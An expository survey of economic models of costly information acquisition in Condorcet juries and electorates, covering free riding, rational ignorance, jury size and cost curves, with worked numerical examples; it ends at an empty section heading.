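# Costly Information in Condorcet Juries and Whether Payments Can Make Jurors Attentive and Truthful

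## Condorcet's theorem and why a vote gives little reason to learn

A Condorcet jury is a group of people who choose by majority vote between two verdicts, one of which is right. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, argued in 1785 that under certain conditions a larger jury is right more often than a smaller one. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists have since applied the model to courts, committees, elections and, more recently, online systems in which paid strangers settle disputes.

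Condorcet took the jurors' knowledge as given, but acquiring it usually takes effort or money. A juror has to read the file, sit through the hearing or pay for advice. A juror who bears this burden alone but shares the benefit with everyone else may prefer to guess or stay away. Much of the later research concerns this temptation and the payments meant to counter it, especially rewards for voting with the majority.

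### The theorem

Condorcet's result needs two conditions. Every juror has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and the jurors are right or wrong independently of one another. Call that probability the precision, q. With an odd number n of jurors, the probability that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of picking k jurors out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k jurors are right, and the sum runs over every k that makes a majority. Condorcet's theorem is that P(n) rises with n and approaches 1.

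When q = 0.75, a single juror is right 75% of the time. With three jurors, the probability that all three are right is 0.422, and the probability that exactly two are right is also 0.422, so the majority is right 84.4% of the time. With five jurors, the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

Squintani, in *Political Economy Theory and Experiments*, proves that accuracy rises by adding jurors two at a time. Two newcomers can change the verdict only if the old majority led by a single vote. Starting from one juror, they overturn a wrong verdict when that juror errs and both of them are right (probability 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 14.1%). They overturn a right verdict when the first juror is right and both of them err (4.7%). The difference, 9.4 percentage points, is the increase from 75% to 84.4%, and it is positive whenever q exceeds one half.

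The independence condition has drawn most of the criticism. Jurors hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar misleads them all at once. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) rejects the claim that huge groups become infallible but defends the more modest claim that larger groups do better. The formula also assumes that q stays the same as n grows, and this assumption matters more here. If members of a big anonymous body feel less responsible and work less hard, q falls as n rises, and a larger jury may be less accurate than a smaller one.

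### Voting as if one's vote decided

Game theorists begin their models a step earlier than Condorcet did. Each juror has a prior, the probability she gives to each verdict being right before she sees any evidence of her own. She then receives a signal, a private, imperfect piece of evidence that points to the right verdict with probability q, and votes after seeing it.

A juror votes informatively if she follows her signal, and sincerely if she votes for the verdict that seems more likely to be right given both the prior and her signal. These votes can differ. Suppose that 80 of 100 defendants are innocent and that signals are correct with probability q = 0.75. A juror will receive a guilty signal for about 15 of the 20 guilty defendants and about 20 of the 80 innocent ones. A defendant with a guilty signal is therefore guilty only 15 times in 35, or 43%, so a sincere juror votes to acquit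 even though an informative one votes to convict.

Unequal stakes can have the same effect. Laslier and Weibull (2006), in *Commitee decisions*, describe a juror who thinks guilt and innocence equally likely but regards convicting an innocent person as twice as bad as acquitting a guilty one. If q is only 0.6, her best choice is to acquit regardless of her signal.

Most proofs of Condorcet's theorem had assumed that jurors vote sincerely. In 1996, Austen-Smith and Banks showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that sincere voting by everyone is not in general an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no juror gains by departing alone. This is true even when the jurors share the same aim of reaching the right verdict.

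A juror's vote matters only when she is pivotal, meaning that her vote changes the verdict given how the others voted. Under majority rule, this happens when the others are tied. A rational juror therefore votes according to what she would believe if she knew that the others were tied.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a jury of nine. A juror who believes the defendant is guilty imagines her colleagues split four to four, and decides to acquit because four competent people would then favour innocence. This argument is a little too quick, because four competent people would also favour guilt. If signals are equally reliable in both directions and the others vote informatively, their votes cancel and she has no reason to change her mind. A tie gives her new information only if signals are more reliable in one direction than in the other. That requirement is mild.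 *Sincere Voting in Large Elections* (Acharya and Meirowitz, 2014) describes equal reliability as a knife-edge case, and as the only case in which sincere voting survives in large electorates in the original model.

*The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the required lopsidedness. People vote on a stricter policy against a virus, which is the right choice only if the virus is high-risk. A "high" signal reaches 90% of voters if the virus is high-risk and 40% if it is not. If both possibilities are equally likely beforehand, a voter with a high signal puts the chance of high risk at 0.9/1.3, or 69%, so a sincere vote and a vote that follows her signal are both for the policy.

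If she now has two colleagues who vote informatively, she is pivotal only when one of them saw "high" and the other "low". This split has an 18% probability if the risk is high and 48% if it is low, because low signals are rare when the risk is high. Taking the split into account, she lowers her estimate of the probability that the risk is high to 46% and votes against the policy. With eight colleagues split four to four, her estimate falls to 4%.

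Strategic voters can still decide well. Han and colleagues also prove that in large votes, any equilibrium that holds up against groups of voters acting together almost always produces the decision an informed majority would want, whereas sincere voting does so only in some cases.

It is also doubtful that many people reason this way. Acharya and Meirowitz find that sincere voting can become an equilibrium again in most large electorates once voters are unsure of each other's motives. Laslier and Weibull get the same result by assuming that jurors slightly dislike voting against their own beliefs. In a large committee, the chance of being pivotal is so small that this dislike outweighs the expected gain from voting strategically. But it gives jurors no reason to learn, because a juror who hasn't looked at the evidence can still vote sincerely on her prior.

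### The private gain from learning

Suppose now that a signal costs c, in money or effort, and that a right verdict is worth v to each juror. Both verdicts are equally likely beforehand and signals are equally reliable in both directions, so that an uninformed juror is right half the time. If she is not pivotal, learning changes nothing. If she is pivotal, her vote is the verdict, and learning raises its chance of being right from 1/2 to q. Her gain is therefore

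(probability of being pivotal) × (q − 1/2) × v,

and she learns only if this is at least c. Martinelli (2003), in *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?*, builds a model of elections on the same product of a pivotal probability and a gain from deciding rightly.

When the other n − 1 jurors have all learned and vote informatively, they are tied with probability C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) × (q(1 − q))^((n − 1)/2). For q = 0.75 this gives:

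| Jurors | Majority right if all learn | Chance that one juror is pivotal | Accuracy added by that juror's learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 100% | 25.0 points |
| 3 | 84.4% | 37.5% | 9.4 points |
| 5 | 89.6% | 21.1% | 5.3 points |
| 11 | 96.6% | 5.8% | 1.5 points |
| 21 | 99.4% | 1.0% | 0.2 points |

The better the jury would be if everybody did the work, the less reason any one member has to do it.

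Every other juror also gains the amount in the last column, so information is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid for it. Suppose a correct verdict is worth 100 to each of three jurors, a signal costs 12, and uninformed jurors toss a coin. Two jurors will find a signal worth buying. The third will not, because her signal is worth only 9.4 to her, although it is worth 28 to the three jurors together. She free rides, saving the cost of a signal while benefiting from the others' information.

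The result is worse when learning costs 20, because no juror can gain more than 12.5 by learning, whether her colleagues have learned or are tossing coins. Nobody learns, so the jury is right half the time and each juror's expected payoff is 50. If all three learned, each would expect 84.4 minus 20, or 64.4.

The economist Anthony Downs had made this case about elections in *Economic Theory of Political Action* in 1957. A citizen should gather information as long as it returns more than it costs. One vote in a large electorate so rarely decides anything that the return is close to zero, however much the citizen stands to lose if the wrong party wins. Downs concluded that even a trivial cost is too much, and that political ignorance is "a highly rational response" to large democracies rather than a sign of apathy, an idea that became known as rational ignorance. He also recognized that a well-informed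 electorate is a public good. Its benefits reach every member of the majority, including those who did nothing to produce them, so each is tempted to evade a share of the cost.

Downs allowed for exceptions, since people may enjoy being informed, expect a very close result, want to sway other voters, or lobby the government. All of these except the close result are reasons to learn that do not depend on the citizen's own vote being decisive. Paying jurors can give them another reason of this kind.

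The theory of voter turnout gives reason to doubt that this calculation captures all of people's motives. Osborne (2025), in *Models in Political Economy*, shows that few people in a large population vote if voting is costly and they care only about affecting the result. If they vote to express themselves, or follow the rule that would be best for society if everyone like them adopted it, turnout does not depend on the size of the electorate. A juror may read the file for similar reasons.

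### Rarely pivotal, well served by others, or indifferent

A juror can lack a reason to learn in three different ways, and it is easy to run them together.

A juror may care about the verdict but stay uninformed because her group is so large that one vote hardly ever matters. This is rational ignorance, and it can occur even when the other jurors know nothing. In a jury of 101 where the other hundred toss coins, they tie 8% of the time, so her learning would add only two percentage points to the jury's accuracy.

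A juror who cares about the verdict may also rely on the others to learn. If her hundred colleagues have all learned, with a precision of 0.75, they tie about once in 22 million trials. Almost all of the fall from 8% comes from their competence, since the jury is the same size. Free riding also occurs in groups too small for rational ignorance to matter. With two colleagues, her chance of being pivotal is 50% if they guess and 37.5% if they have learned. Even when voting is free, an uninformed juror who cares may prefer to abstain because she might outvote better informed people, which is known as the swing voter's curse.

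An outcome-neutral juror, who cares only about pay and effort, has v = 0. Her gain from learning is zero whether the jury has 101 members, three or one, so making her vote more decisive does not help. Many strangers paid to serve as jurors online are presumably close to this case.

Theorists have mostly studied jurors who are indifferent to the outcome separately from those who care about it. Han and colleagues point out that research on paying people for information requires them to be indifferent to the outcome, whereas voters care about the outcome and are not paid. The right verdict is usually unknown, so indifferent jurors' pay cannot be based on it. The common substitute is an agreement payment, which depends on whether a juror's vote matches the votes of other jurors. An agreement payment that goes to those who voted with the winning side is called a majority-contingent reward.

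### Kinds of evidence

Most of what researchers know about these incentives comes from equilibrium theory. By assuming how jurors respond to incentives, researchers can prove that a given payment makes learning worthwhile, or that no payment of a certain form can. These proofs do not show whether people respond that way, or which equilibrium they will reach when there are several. Researchers can also simulate jurors over many rounds and in cases too complicated to solve algebraically, but the reliability of the results depends on how realistic the programmed behaviour is.

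In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the price of a signal and knows the right answer, so they can record which jurors buy information and measure how much accuracy the jury loses when some do not. However, the stakes and tasks tend to be artificial. Field experiments use more natural tasks, but the experimenter gives up some control.

Records of working systems come from real disputes with real money at stake, but usually nobody knows which verdicts were right. The records show how often jurors agreed, but not whether a unanimous jury read the file or all made the same obvious guess. Some existing data do include the right answers. Miller (1996), in *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*, used multiple-choice tests and election surveys and found that majorities did better than the average individual. This is good evidence for Condorcet's arithmetic, but it has less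 bearing on the cost of information, since people who take a test have their own marks as a reason to study.

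## Theory: jurors who either pay attention or do not

The simplest models of costly information give the signal one fixed price, as in the examples above.

Mukhopadhaya (2003), in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, used this idea to argue that a larger jury may decide worse, because each juror on it has less reason to pay attention in court. But judges in the United States had said that 6-person juries are inferior to 12-person ones, and Condorcet's theorem seems to support them.

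### The attention game

*A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem* (Bag, Levine and Spencer, 2005) restates the model. Each of n jurors decides, without knowing what the others do, whether to pay attention at a cost c. Guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and a correct verdict is worth 1 to every juror. Attentive jurors vote as their signals indicate. Mukhopadhaya assumed that inattentive jurors follow the majority of the informed ones, while Bag and colleagues assume that they abstain. Either way, the majority of the signals determines the verdict, and a coin toss breaks ties.

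The gain from the k-th signal, when k − 1 other jurors have attended, is

B(k) = (q − 1/2) × C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2) × (q(1 − q))^((k − 1)/2) if k is odd,

B(k) = 0 if k is even.

The formula for odd k is familiar, but the zero for even k is more surprising. If one juror has paid attention, a second can agree with her, which changes nothing, or disagree, which produces a tie. A coin toss then decides the verdict and is right half the time, as is the first juror's signal when the two disagree. With q = 0.75, two attentive jurors are both right in 56.25% of trials and split in 37.5%. The coin is right in half of the splits, so the verdict is right in 56.25 + 18.75 = 75% of trials, the same as with one attentive juror.

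Mukhopadhaya looked for a symmetric equilibrium, in which every juror pays attention with the same probability s. This probability can also be interpreted as the share of potential jurors who are attentive. If nobody knows who they are, each juror faces the same uncertainty about her colleagues as if they had each decided at random.

### Three jurors and a price of 0.1

If q = 0.75 and c = 0.1, a juror who decides alone gains 0.25 by attending, so she attends and is right 75% of the time.

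Now add two more jurors. All three cannot attend in equilibrium, because the third signal adds only 0.094 and costs 0.1. Nor can all three doze, because then a signal would add 0.25. In the symmetric equilibrium each attends with some probability s between 0 and 1. From one juror's point of view, there are three possibilities:

- Neither colleague attends, with probability (1 − s)^2, and her signal adds 0.25.
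- Exactly one attends, with probability 2s(1 − s), and her signal adds nothing.
- Both attend, with probability s^2, and her signal adds 0.25 × 0.375, or 0.094.

She is willing to leave the choice to chance only if her expected gain equals the cost:

0.25 × [(1 − s)^2 + 0.375 s^2] = 0.1.

This simplifies to 1.375 s^2 − 2s + 0.6 = 0, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.42.

Nobody attends in 19.2% of trials, and the verdict is then a coin toss. One or two jurors attend in 73.2%, and the verdict is right three times in four. All three attend in only 7.6%, and the verdict is then right 84.4% of the time. Altogether, the jury is right in

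0.192 × 0.5 + 0.732 × 0.75 + 0.076 × 0.844 = 0.709

of its trials. Three jurors are less accurate than one of them would be alone, and far less accurate than they would be if they all attended. They would even be glad to be forced to attend. Each would then expect 0.844 − 0.1 = 0.744, whereas in equilibrium each expects 0.667.

Solving the same equation for larger juries gives:

| Jurors | Chance that each attends | Chance that nobody attends | Verdict right |
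|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 42% | 19% | 70.9% |
| 6 | 20% | 25% | 69.6% |
| 12 | 10% | 29% | 68.9% |

In each of the three larger juries, slightly more than one juror pays attention on average, but the number varies. Sometimes two pay attention and the second's effort is wasted, and sometimes nobody does. As the jury grows without limit, accuracy levels off at about 68%. On these numbers, the judges who preferred twelve jurors to six were wrong, because six are more accurate, though by less than one percentage point.

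The reason for the decline is easiest to see when attention reveals the truth for certain and jurors share what they know, a case that *Should Jurors Deliberate?* (Guha, 2017) solves exactly. One attentive juror is then enough, and if nobody attends, the jury guesses. Attending helps only if all the other jurors are inattentive, in which case it raises accuracy from 1/2 to 1. A juror is therefore indifferent when the probability that all the others are inattentive is 2c, or 20% at a cost c of 0.1. In a larger jury, each juror attends less often, by just enough to keep this probability at 2c. The whole jury is inattentive if she is inattentive too, which makes this outcome more likely as the jury grows. A single juror is always right, three are right 95.5% of the time, and accuracy falls towards 90% (in general, 1 − c) for very large juries.

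According to Li and Suen's *Decision-making in Committees* (2009), Mukhopadhaya shows that each member of a larger committee gathers information with a smaller probability, and he finds examples in which the larger committee is less often right. A larger committee can therefore be less accurate, but whether it is depends on the numbers. If the cost in the three-juror example falls from 0.1 to 0.09, the third signal is worth acquiring, so there is an equilibrium in which all three jurors attend and the jury is right 84.4% of the time. But there is still another equilibrium in which each juror attends with a probability of about 0.48 and the jury is right 72% of the time. The model does not determine which equilibrium the jurors will reach.

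### If some jurors attend and others never do

Bag and colleagues object that identical jurors need not behave identically. Suppose one of the three always attends and the other two never do. By stopping, the attentive juror would save 0.1 but lose 0.25. The others would gain nothing by starting, because a second signal is worthless. This is also an equilibrium, and the jury is right 75% of the time.

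More generally, Bag and colleagues find equilibria in which k of the n jurors behave as they would in a jury of k and the rest are never attentive, so the extra jurors do not reduce accuracy. If the jurors settle on the most accurate of these equilibria, accuracy reaches a maximum at some jury size and stays there as the jury grows.

No one kind of equilibrium is better for every juror, which might have been a reason to expect the jurors to choose it. In the three-juror example, the lone attentive juror in the unequal equilibrium expects 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65, slightly less than the 0.667 she would expect in the symmetric equilibrium, while the two inattentive jurors each expect 0.75. Bag and colleagues conclude that ruling out the unequal equilibria is arbitrary, and that the case for small juries is weaker than Mukhopadhaya thought.

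According to Guha, Mukhopadhaya's defence is that identical jurors have no obvious way to decide which of them will do the work. Guha adds that jurors do not talk to each other before the trial, and that if they did, they would have to find some way to compensate whoever paid attention. This seems persuasive for strangers who serve together once. It seems less so for a standing committee, which can ask one member to read the file and report back, so that surplus members are probably just idle.

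### What an inattentive jury does

Mukhopadhaya also assumed that a jury with no attentive members always reaches the wrong verdict, even though a coin toss would be right half the time. He maintained that a more natural assumption would increase free riding but would not change the findings qualitatively. Bag and colleagues found that the assumption affects the best jury size. With q = 0.75 and a cost of 0.1, accuracy is highest with three jurors under Mukhopadhaya's assumption, but with one juror if an inattentive jury tosses a coin.

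The difference arises because the prospect of certain error gives jurors a strong reason to attend. In a jury of three, it raises the probability that each juror attends from 42% to 75%, and the jury is right 77.7% of the time, slightly more often than a single juror. A jury of twelve is right 74.1% of the time. Mukhopadhaya's assumption therefore makes juries look more accurate than the realistic one does, and correcting it strengthens his case against large juries.

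What inattentive jurors do with their votes matters at least as much. *Voting with endogenous information acquisition* (Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim, 2017) sets out a version in which everyone has to vote and uninformed jurors choose at random. With the same precision and cost, three jurors each attend with a probability of 89% and are right 81% of the time, a clear improvement on abstention. An inattentive juror does more harm here because her random vote can cancel an informed one. Guessing also makes a tie between the other two jurors more likely when only one of them has attended. But with five jurors, nobody attends. Even if the other four all guess, their votes tie only 37.5% of the time, so a signal adds 0.25 × 0.375 = 0.094, just below its cost. Adding two jurors therefore lowers accuracy from 81% to 50% in this symmetric equilibrium.

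*Secret ballots and costly information gathering* (Guha, 2016) finds a similar decline when jurors who pay attention learn the truth and all jurors vote in secret without deliberating, as they do in Brazil and did in classical Athens. When attention costs 0.1, the verdict is right 96.5% of the time with three jurors, 85.5% with seven and 62% with fifteen. With more than fifteen jurors, nobody pays attention.

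Guha compares these juries with ones that deliberate and concludes that forbidding discussion makes small juries more accurate, provided attention takes little enough effort, and large juries less accurate. A jury of three is right 96.5% of the time without discussion and 95.5% with it. The difference is much larger in a large jury, which is still right at least 90% of the time if it deliberates but is guessing if it does not. Discussion makes free riding more tempting, but it also lets one informed juror make up for the inattention of all the others.

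### Counting the cost of attention

Accuracy alone leaves out the time jurors spend paying attention, so Bag and colleagues subtract the jurors' total expected cost from the probability of a correct verdict. In the example where an inattentive jury tosses a coin, one juror yields 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65, three yield about 0.58 and twelve about 0.57. A single juror also has the highest net value under Mukhopadhaya's assumption that an inattentive jury errs, even though three jurors are then more accurate than one. Bag and colleagues suggest that free riding may make any jury worth less than a single judge or magistrate.

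That conclusion depends on a questionable calculation, which adds up every juror's cost but counts the value of the verdict only once, as if it mattered to one person. Under the assumption that an inattentive jury errs, moving from one juror to three raises accuracy by 2.7 percentage points and total costs by 0.125. If five people each value a correct verdict at 1, three jurors are the better choice, and presumably more than five people care about most verdicts that anyone would convene a jury over. Under the coin-toss assumption, however, counting more beneficiaries does not help the larger jury, because a single juror has lower costs and is more accurate than a larger jury in the symmetric equilibrium.

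### Why an oversized committee may lose little

Koriyama and Szentes (2009), in *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, measure welfare as the value of a decision to the whole population minus the cost of the signals bought to make it. In their model, k people picked at random from a population of N form a committee to choose between two options. Each member may buy one signal at a fixed cost c, and the committee then makes the best decision the purchased signals allow. The model leaves out voting and discussion, on the grounds that people with the same aim have no reason to hide what they know.

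Let g(n) be one person's gain from another signal when the committee already has n signals. The central assumption is that g is log-convex, meaning that the ratio g(n + 1)/g(n) rises with n. Because the gains must eventually shrink to zero, this implies that each signal is worth less than the one before, by a proportion that gets smaller at each step.

Suppose, for example, that a juror's signal is a number drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 if the defendant is guilty and on −1 if innocent. A number near zero is weak evidence and one far from zero is strong. If both verdicts are equally likely beforehand and both errors equally bad, the best decision is right 84.1% of the time with one signal, 92.1% with two, 95.8% with three and 97.7% with four. The gains are 34.1, 8.0, 3.7 and 1.9 percentage points. The second gain is 23% of the first, the third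 is 46% of the second, and the fourth is 51% of the third, so the ratio rises with each signal. Koriyama and Szentes prove that normally distributed signals always satisfy the assumption when, as here, an uninformed committee would be indifferent between the two options. Otherwise the signals must be precise enough.

K is the size of the largest committee in which every member buys a signal. If a signal costs 0.03 in the normal example, K is 3, because the third signal is worth 0.037 to a member and the fourth only 0.019. In committees of up to K members, buying is each member's best choice whatever the others do, and welfare rises with size. Larger committees have many equilibria, in which some members buy for certain, others buy with the same probability, and the rest do not buy.

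Koriyama and Szentes show that the best committee size, k*, is either K or K + 1. They agree with Mukhopadhaya that adding members beyond some limit does not help and may do harm. Their main theorem bounds this harm by showing that any committee larger than k* gives higher welfare, even in its worst equilibrium, than a committee of k* − 2 members.

The proof starts from the members who buy a signal with some probability between 0 and 1. Such a member must be indifferent between buying and not buying, so the others' purchases have lowered the average value of another signal to its cost. Log-convexity then implies that the decision, even without her signal, is better on average than one based on K − 1 signals for certain. Because k* is at most K + 1, K − 1 is at least k* − 2.

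In the normal example with a cost of 0.03, three members all buy and are right 95.8% of the time. An unlimited committee where everyone buys with the same tiny probability is right 94.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for a committee of two. In Koriyama and Szentes's example with a population of 100 and much cheaper signals, the best committee has twelve members, so even a committee of all 100 does better than one of ten. They conclude that designing committees carefully may matter less than people had thought, and that when the quality of the available information is uncertain, it may be best to risk making the committee too large rather than too small.

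Their defence of the fixed price is less convincing. Unlike Martinelli, who lets voters buy slightly better information for slightly more money, they argue that even useless information has some unavoidable cost. A reader has to pay for a newspaper that she throws away, and a juror has to sit through a trial even if she does not listen. But because the juror has to sit there either way, only the additional effort of listening can affect her choice to pay attention.

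### Signals that come in only two kinds

This theorem does not apply to Mukhopadhaya's model, so it does not correct his result. Koriyama and Szentes prove that log-convexity fails whenever the signal is binary, meaning that it indicates one verdict or the other with a fixed reliability. In the example with q = 0.75, successive signals add 25, 0, 9.4, 0 and 5.3 percentage points. These gains do not fall steadily, and the ratio of one gain to the previous one is undefined whenever the previous one is zero.

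The conclusion can fail as well as the proof. Suppose q is still 0.75 and attention costs only 0.05. A jury of five then has an equilibrium in which all five jurors attend and the jury is right 89.6% of the time. But a jury of five or five hundred also has an equilibrium in which one juror attends, the rest do nothing, and the jury is right 75% of the time. Koriyama and Szentes point out that such an equilibrium exists even if information is free. A large committee can therefore do much worse than the best small one, which their theorem rules out for log-convex gains.

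The failure depends on the signal having exactly two values. If an attentive juror sometimes learns nothing, so that her signal can be right, wrong or blank, log-convexity holds when her non-blank signals are reliable enough.

Koriyama and Szentes consider it realistic that evidence varies in strength, since one juror may lean slightly towards guilt while another is sure of innocence. They concede that assuming a binary signal is less troubling when members only vote, because members cannot show in a vote how strong their evidence is. In the normal example, if jurors could say only "guilty" or "innocent", each vote would be right 84.1% of the time, and a second informed vote would again add nothing to the first. The reassurance about oversized committees therefore best suits groups that discuss their evidence before deciding, and Mukhopadhaya's warning applies more directly to groups that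 only vote.

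## Theory: voters who choose how much to learn

A voter can also learn a little, for example by glancing at a headline instead of reading the party manifestos. Martinelli (2006; draft 2003) lets each voter buy a signal of any precision 1/2 + x at a cost C(x). Knowing nothing (x = 0) costs nothing, and each further step in precision costs more than the one before.

In this model, voters in a large electorate become almost completely ignorant, as Downs expected, but the electorate may still choose well if learning a little is easy enough.

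### How much one voter buys

Suppose again that both options are equally likely to be right, that a right decision is worth v to each of n voters, and that everybody votes. Let P be the probability that a voter is pivotal. If she buys precision 1/2 + x and follows her signal, the part of her payoff that she can influence is

P × (1/2 + x) × v − C(x).

At the best x, a little more precision costs exactly as much as it returns:

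P × v = C′(x),

where C′(x) is the marginal cost, the cost per unit of a small increase in x. If all the other voters have chosen the same x, then for large n

P ≈ (0.8/√n) × (1 − 4x²)^((n − 1)/2).

The first factor is the probability of a tie among voters who toss coins, which reflects rational ignorance. The second reflects free riding, since it shrinks as the other voters become better informed. As x rises, P therefore falls and the marginal cost rises, so only one value of x can satisfy the condition. As n grows, P and x both tend to zero.

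### Less effort from more people

Whether the electorate chooses well depends on how fast x falls as n grows. The right option's expected vote share is 1/2 + x, and the actual share varies around this with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n). Quadrupling the number of voters halves the standard deviation, so the electorate is just as accurate if each voter's x is also halved.

In a close race, quadrupling the electorate also halves P, so the marginal cost has to halve. If C(x) = x², the marginal cost is 2x, so x halves and the fall in effort cancels the gain from numbers. If C(x) = x³, the marginal cost is 3x², which halves when x falls by only 29%, so accuracy improves. The improvement makes ties rarer, which lowers x further, but never by enough to undo the gain. If C(x) = x^1.5, the marginal cost halves only when x falls to a quarter of its original value, so accuracy gets worse.

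For v = 1, the probability that the electorate chooses rightly is:

| Voters | C(x) = x^1.5 | C(x) = x² | C(x) = x³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 79.3% | 91.1% |
| 101 | 52.3% | 74.2% | 95.3% |
| 1,001 | 50.7% | 74.2% | 98.0% |
| No limit | 50% | 74.1% | 100% |

Even in the last column, each of the 1,001 voters is right only 53.2% of the time. More generally, if C(x) = x^g, the majority's accuracy tends to 1/2 as the number of voters grows when g is between 1 and 2, and to 1 when g is greater than 2.

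The limit for g = 2 rises from 74% to about 96% if a right decision is worth ten times as much to each voter. It falls if some voters are partisans, who vote the same way whatever the evidence and so have no use for information. If half the electorate are partisans, equally divided between the two sides, the limit is about 65%.

Voters still spend too little when g = 2. With 1,001 voters and v = 1, they spend about 0.1 on information in total, a tenth of what a right decision is worth to one voter. If everyone doubled x, total spending would rise to about 0.4, and the chance of a right decision would rise from 74% to 90%, which would benefit all 1,001 voters.

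Martinelli also proves that if voters keep learning as the electorate grows, the winning margin, as a share of the votes, tends to zero. If it didn't, each voter's chance of being pivotal would be too small to make learning worthwhile. Landslides in large electorates are therefore hard to reconcile with the model, unless the voters learned nothing or learned for some reason other than to influence the result.

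### Whether poor information is cheap

These results depend on the cost curve near x = 0, because voters in a large electorate buy hardly any information. Martinelli distinguishes cases by the marginal cost at zero, C′(0), and by how fast the marginal cost starts to rise, C″(0):

- If C′(0) is positive, nobody learns once the electorate is large enough, and accuracy is 1/2.
- If C′(0) is zero but C″(0) is infinite, voters always learn something, but accuracy still tends to 1/2.
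- If C′(0) is zero and C″(0) is positive and finite, accuracy tends to a value between 1/2 and 1.
- If both are zero, accuracy tends to 1.

Even a tiny positive marginal cost at zero stops voters from acquiring information once the electorate is large enough. For example, if raising precision from 50% to 51% costs one ten-thousandth of v, nobody will do it when there are more than about 6,400 voters.

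C′(0) = 0 means that a signal's cost per unit of precision gain approaches zero as the gain does. With C(x) = x², for example, halving the precision gain cuts the cost to a quarter. A voter who faces a fixed price can halve her average precision gain only by buying a signal half as often, which only halves her average cost. This is why nobody was attentive in the five-person jury with a fixed price and compulsory voting.

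Martinelli argues that people come across politics in everyday life whether they want to or not, so C(x) may represent only the effort of paying a little attention. If they absorb some information without effort, their precision never falls to 1/2 and Condorcet's theorem still holds. Downs had doubted that people would absorb even free information. Koriyama and Szentes reply that any fixed cost, however small, rules out the perfect accuracy Martinelli finds in the limit, though they conjecture that the loss is small.

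The defence seems reasonable for elections but is weaker for a juror with a technical file, who may spend the first hour just finding out what the dispute is about.

In the model, voters also respond to very small probabilities. With ten million voters and C(x) = x², each voter has a roughly one in 5,000 chance of being pivotal, which leads her to learn just enough to be right about 50.01% of the time. A voter who rounds this chance down to zero learns nothing. Martinelli acknowledges the problem but thinks voters may be just as likely to exaggerate the importance of their votes.

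### Voters with different costs

The models so far give every voter the same cost curve. In *Rational Ignorance and Voting Behavior* (Martinelli 2005), information costs some voters less than others. Voters can buy only one quality of signal, and the share who buy it falls to zero as the electorate grows. But if some voters' costs are arbitrarily close to zero, an electorate of any size has an equilibrium in which somebody buys the signal, and voters are better off in it than in any equilibrium where nobody does. If even the lowest cost is above zero, nobody in a large enough electorate buys the signal.

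Suppose, for example, that a signal has precision 0.75, that v = 1, and that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.125. A voter buys the signal if her cost is below P × 0.25, so a share 2P of the electorate buys it. The average gain in precision across all voters is 2P × 0.25, or P/2, which is the gain each voter would buy if C(x) = x². This electorate is therefore also right about 74% of the time, but only about 41 of its 1,001 voters are informed. Each of those 41 is right 75% of the time, and the rest are guessing.

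Triossi's *Costly information acquisition* (2009) combines the two models, so that voters differ in skill and also choose how much to learn. This makes the electorate much less accurate. Suppose that v = 1 and that a voter's cost is x² + ax, where a is how hard she finds it to learn, spread evenly between 0 and 1 across voters. Her marginal cost is 2x + a, so she learns only if a is less than P. With 1,001 voters, about 25 learn anything, and those 25 are right only 50.6% of the time on average. The electorate is right 50.4% of the time, compared with 74% if everyone were as skilled as the best voter.

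As the electorate grows, the share of voters who learn and the amount each of them learns both fall in proportion to P. The average gain in precision therefore falls in proportion to P², or roughly 1/n, which is too fast for the added voters to offset. Triossi proves that accuracy tends to 1/2 for all but special cost functions. For accuracy to stay above 1/2 in the limit, marginal cost must stay nearly flat around zero both as precision rises and as skill falls.

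Triossi shows that accuracy would stay above 1/2 if only sufficiently skilled people could vote, with a stricter cutoff for larger populations. Teaching the least skilled would also keep accuracy above 1/2, and Triossi prefers this interpretation. However, everyone in this model has to vote, so part of the loss in accuracy comes from uninformed people who would do better to abstain.

### Signals of varying strength

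Restricting signals to two values mattered a great deal when information had a fixed cost, but it matters less here. Kitahara and Sekiguchi (2005), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem or Rational Ignorance*, allow signals of many strengths and show that if the model and the voters treat the two options alike, all that matters is how often the right option looks better to a voter. They also look for equilibria in which some voters learn more than others, and find that accuracy tends to the same limit in all of them. In a large electorate with C(x) = x², every voter chooses the same precision, so there are no specialists like the lone attentive juror of the previous section.

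*The Condorcet Jury Theorem with Information Acquisition* (2021) appears to contradict Martinelli's result. In its model, signals are normally distributed, and the amount of information is the inverse of the signal's variance. Accuracy then tends to 1 if and only if the marginal cost of information at zero is zero, with no further condition on C″(0), even when members can vote only yes or no. The paper attributes the difference to Martinelli's coarser signals.

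The unit of measurement is a more likely explanation. For a weak normal signal, x is proportional to the square root of the inverse variance, so a fixed price per unit of inverse variance gives a cost proportional to x². A marginal cost of zero when information is measured by inverse variance is therefore the same condition as C″(0) = 0 when it is measured by x. For the same reason, the paper seems wrong to conclude that voters in a large group buy no information if that price is positive. When the two options are equally attractive beforehand, a positive price corresponds to Martinelli's case of C(x) = x², in which everyone buys a little.

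A committee may lean towards one option before its members learn anything. In one example, the other option has only a 10% chance of being right, and wrongly choosing it is somewhat worse than wrongly rejecting it. Members can report how strong their evidence is. Nobody buys information in committees of up to eight, but everybody does in a committee of nine.

One weak signal can't overturn such a strong prior, so it is worthless unless other members also have some evidence. A member therefore has more reason to learn when others do, rather than less, as in free riding.

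### When others' learning encourages one's own

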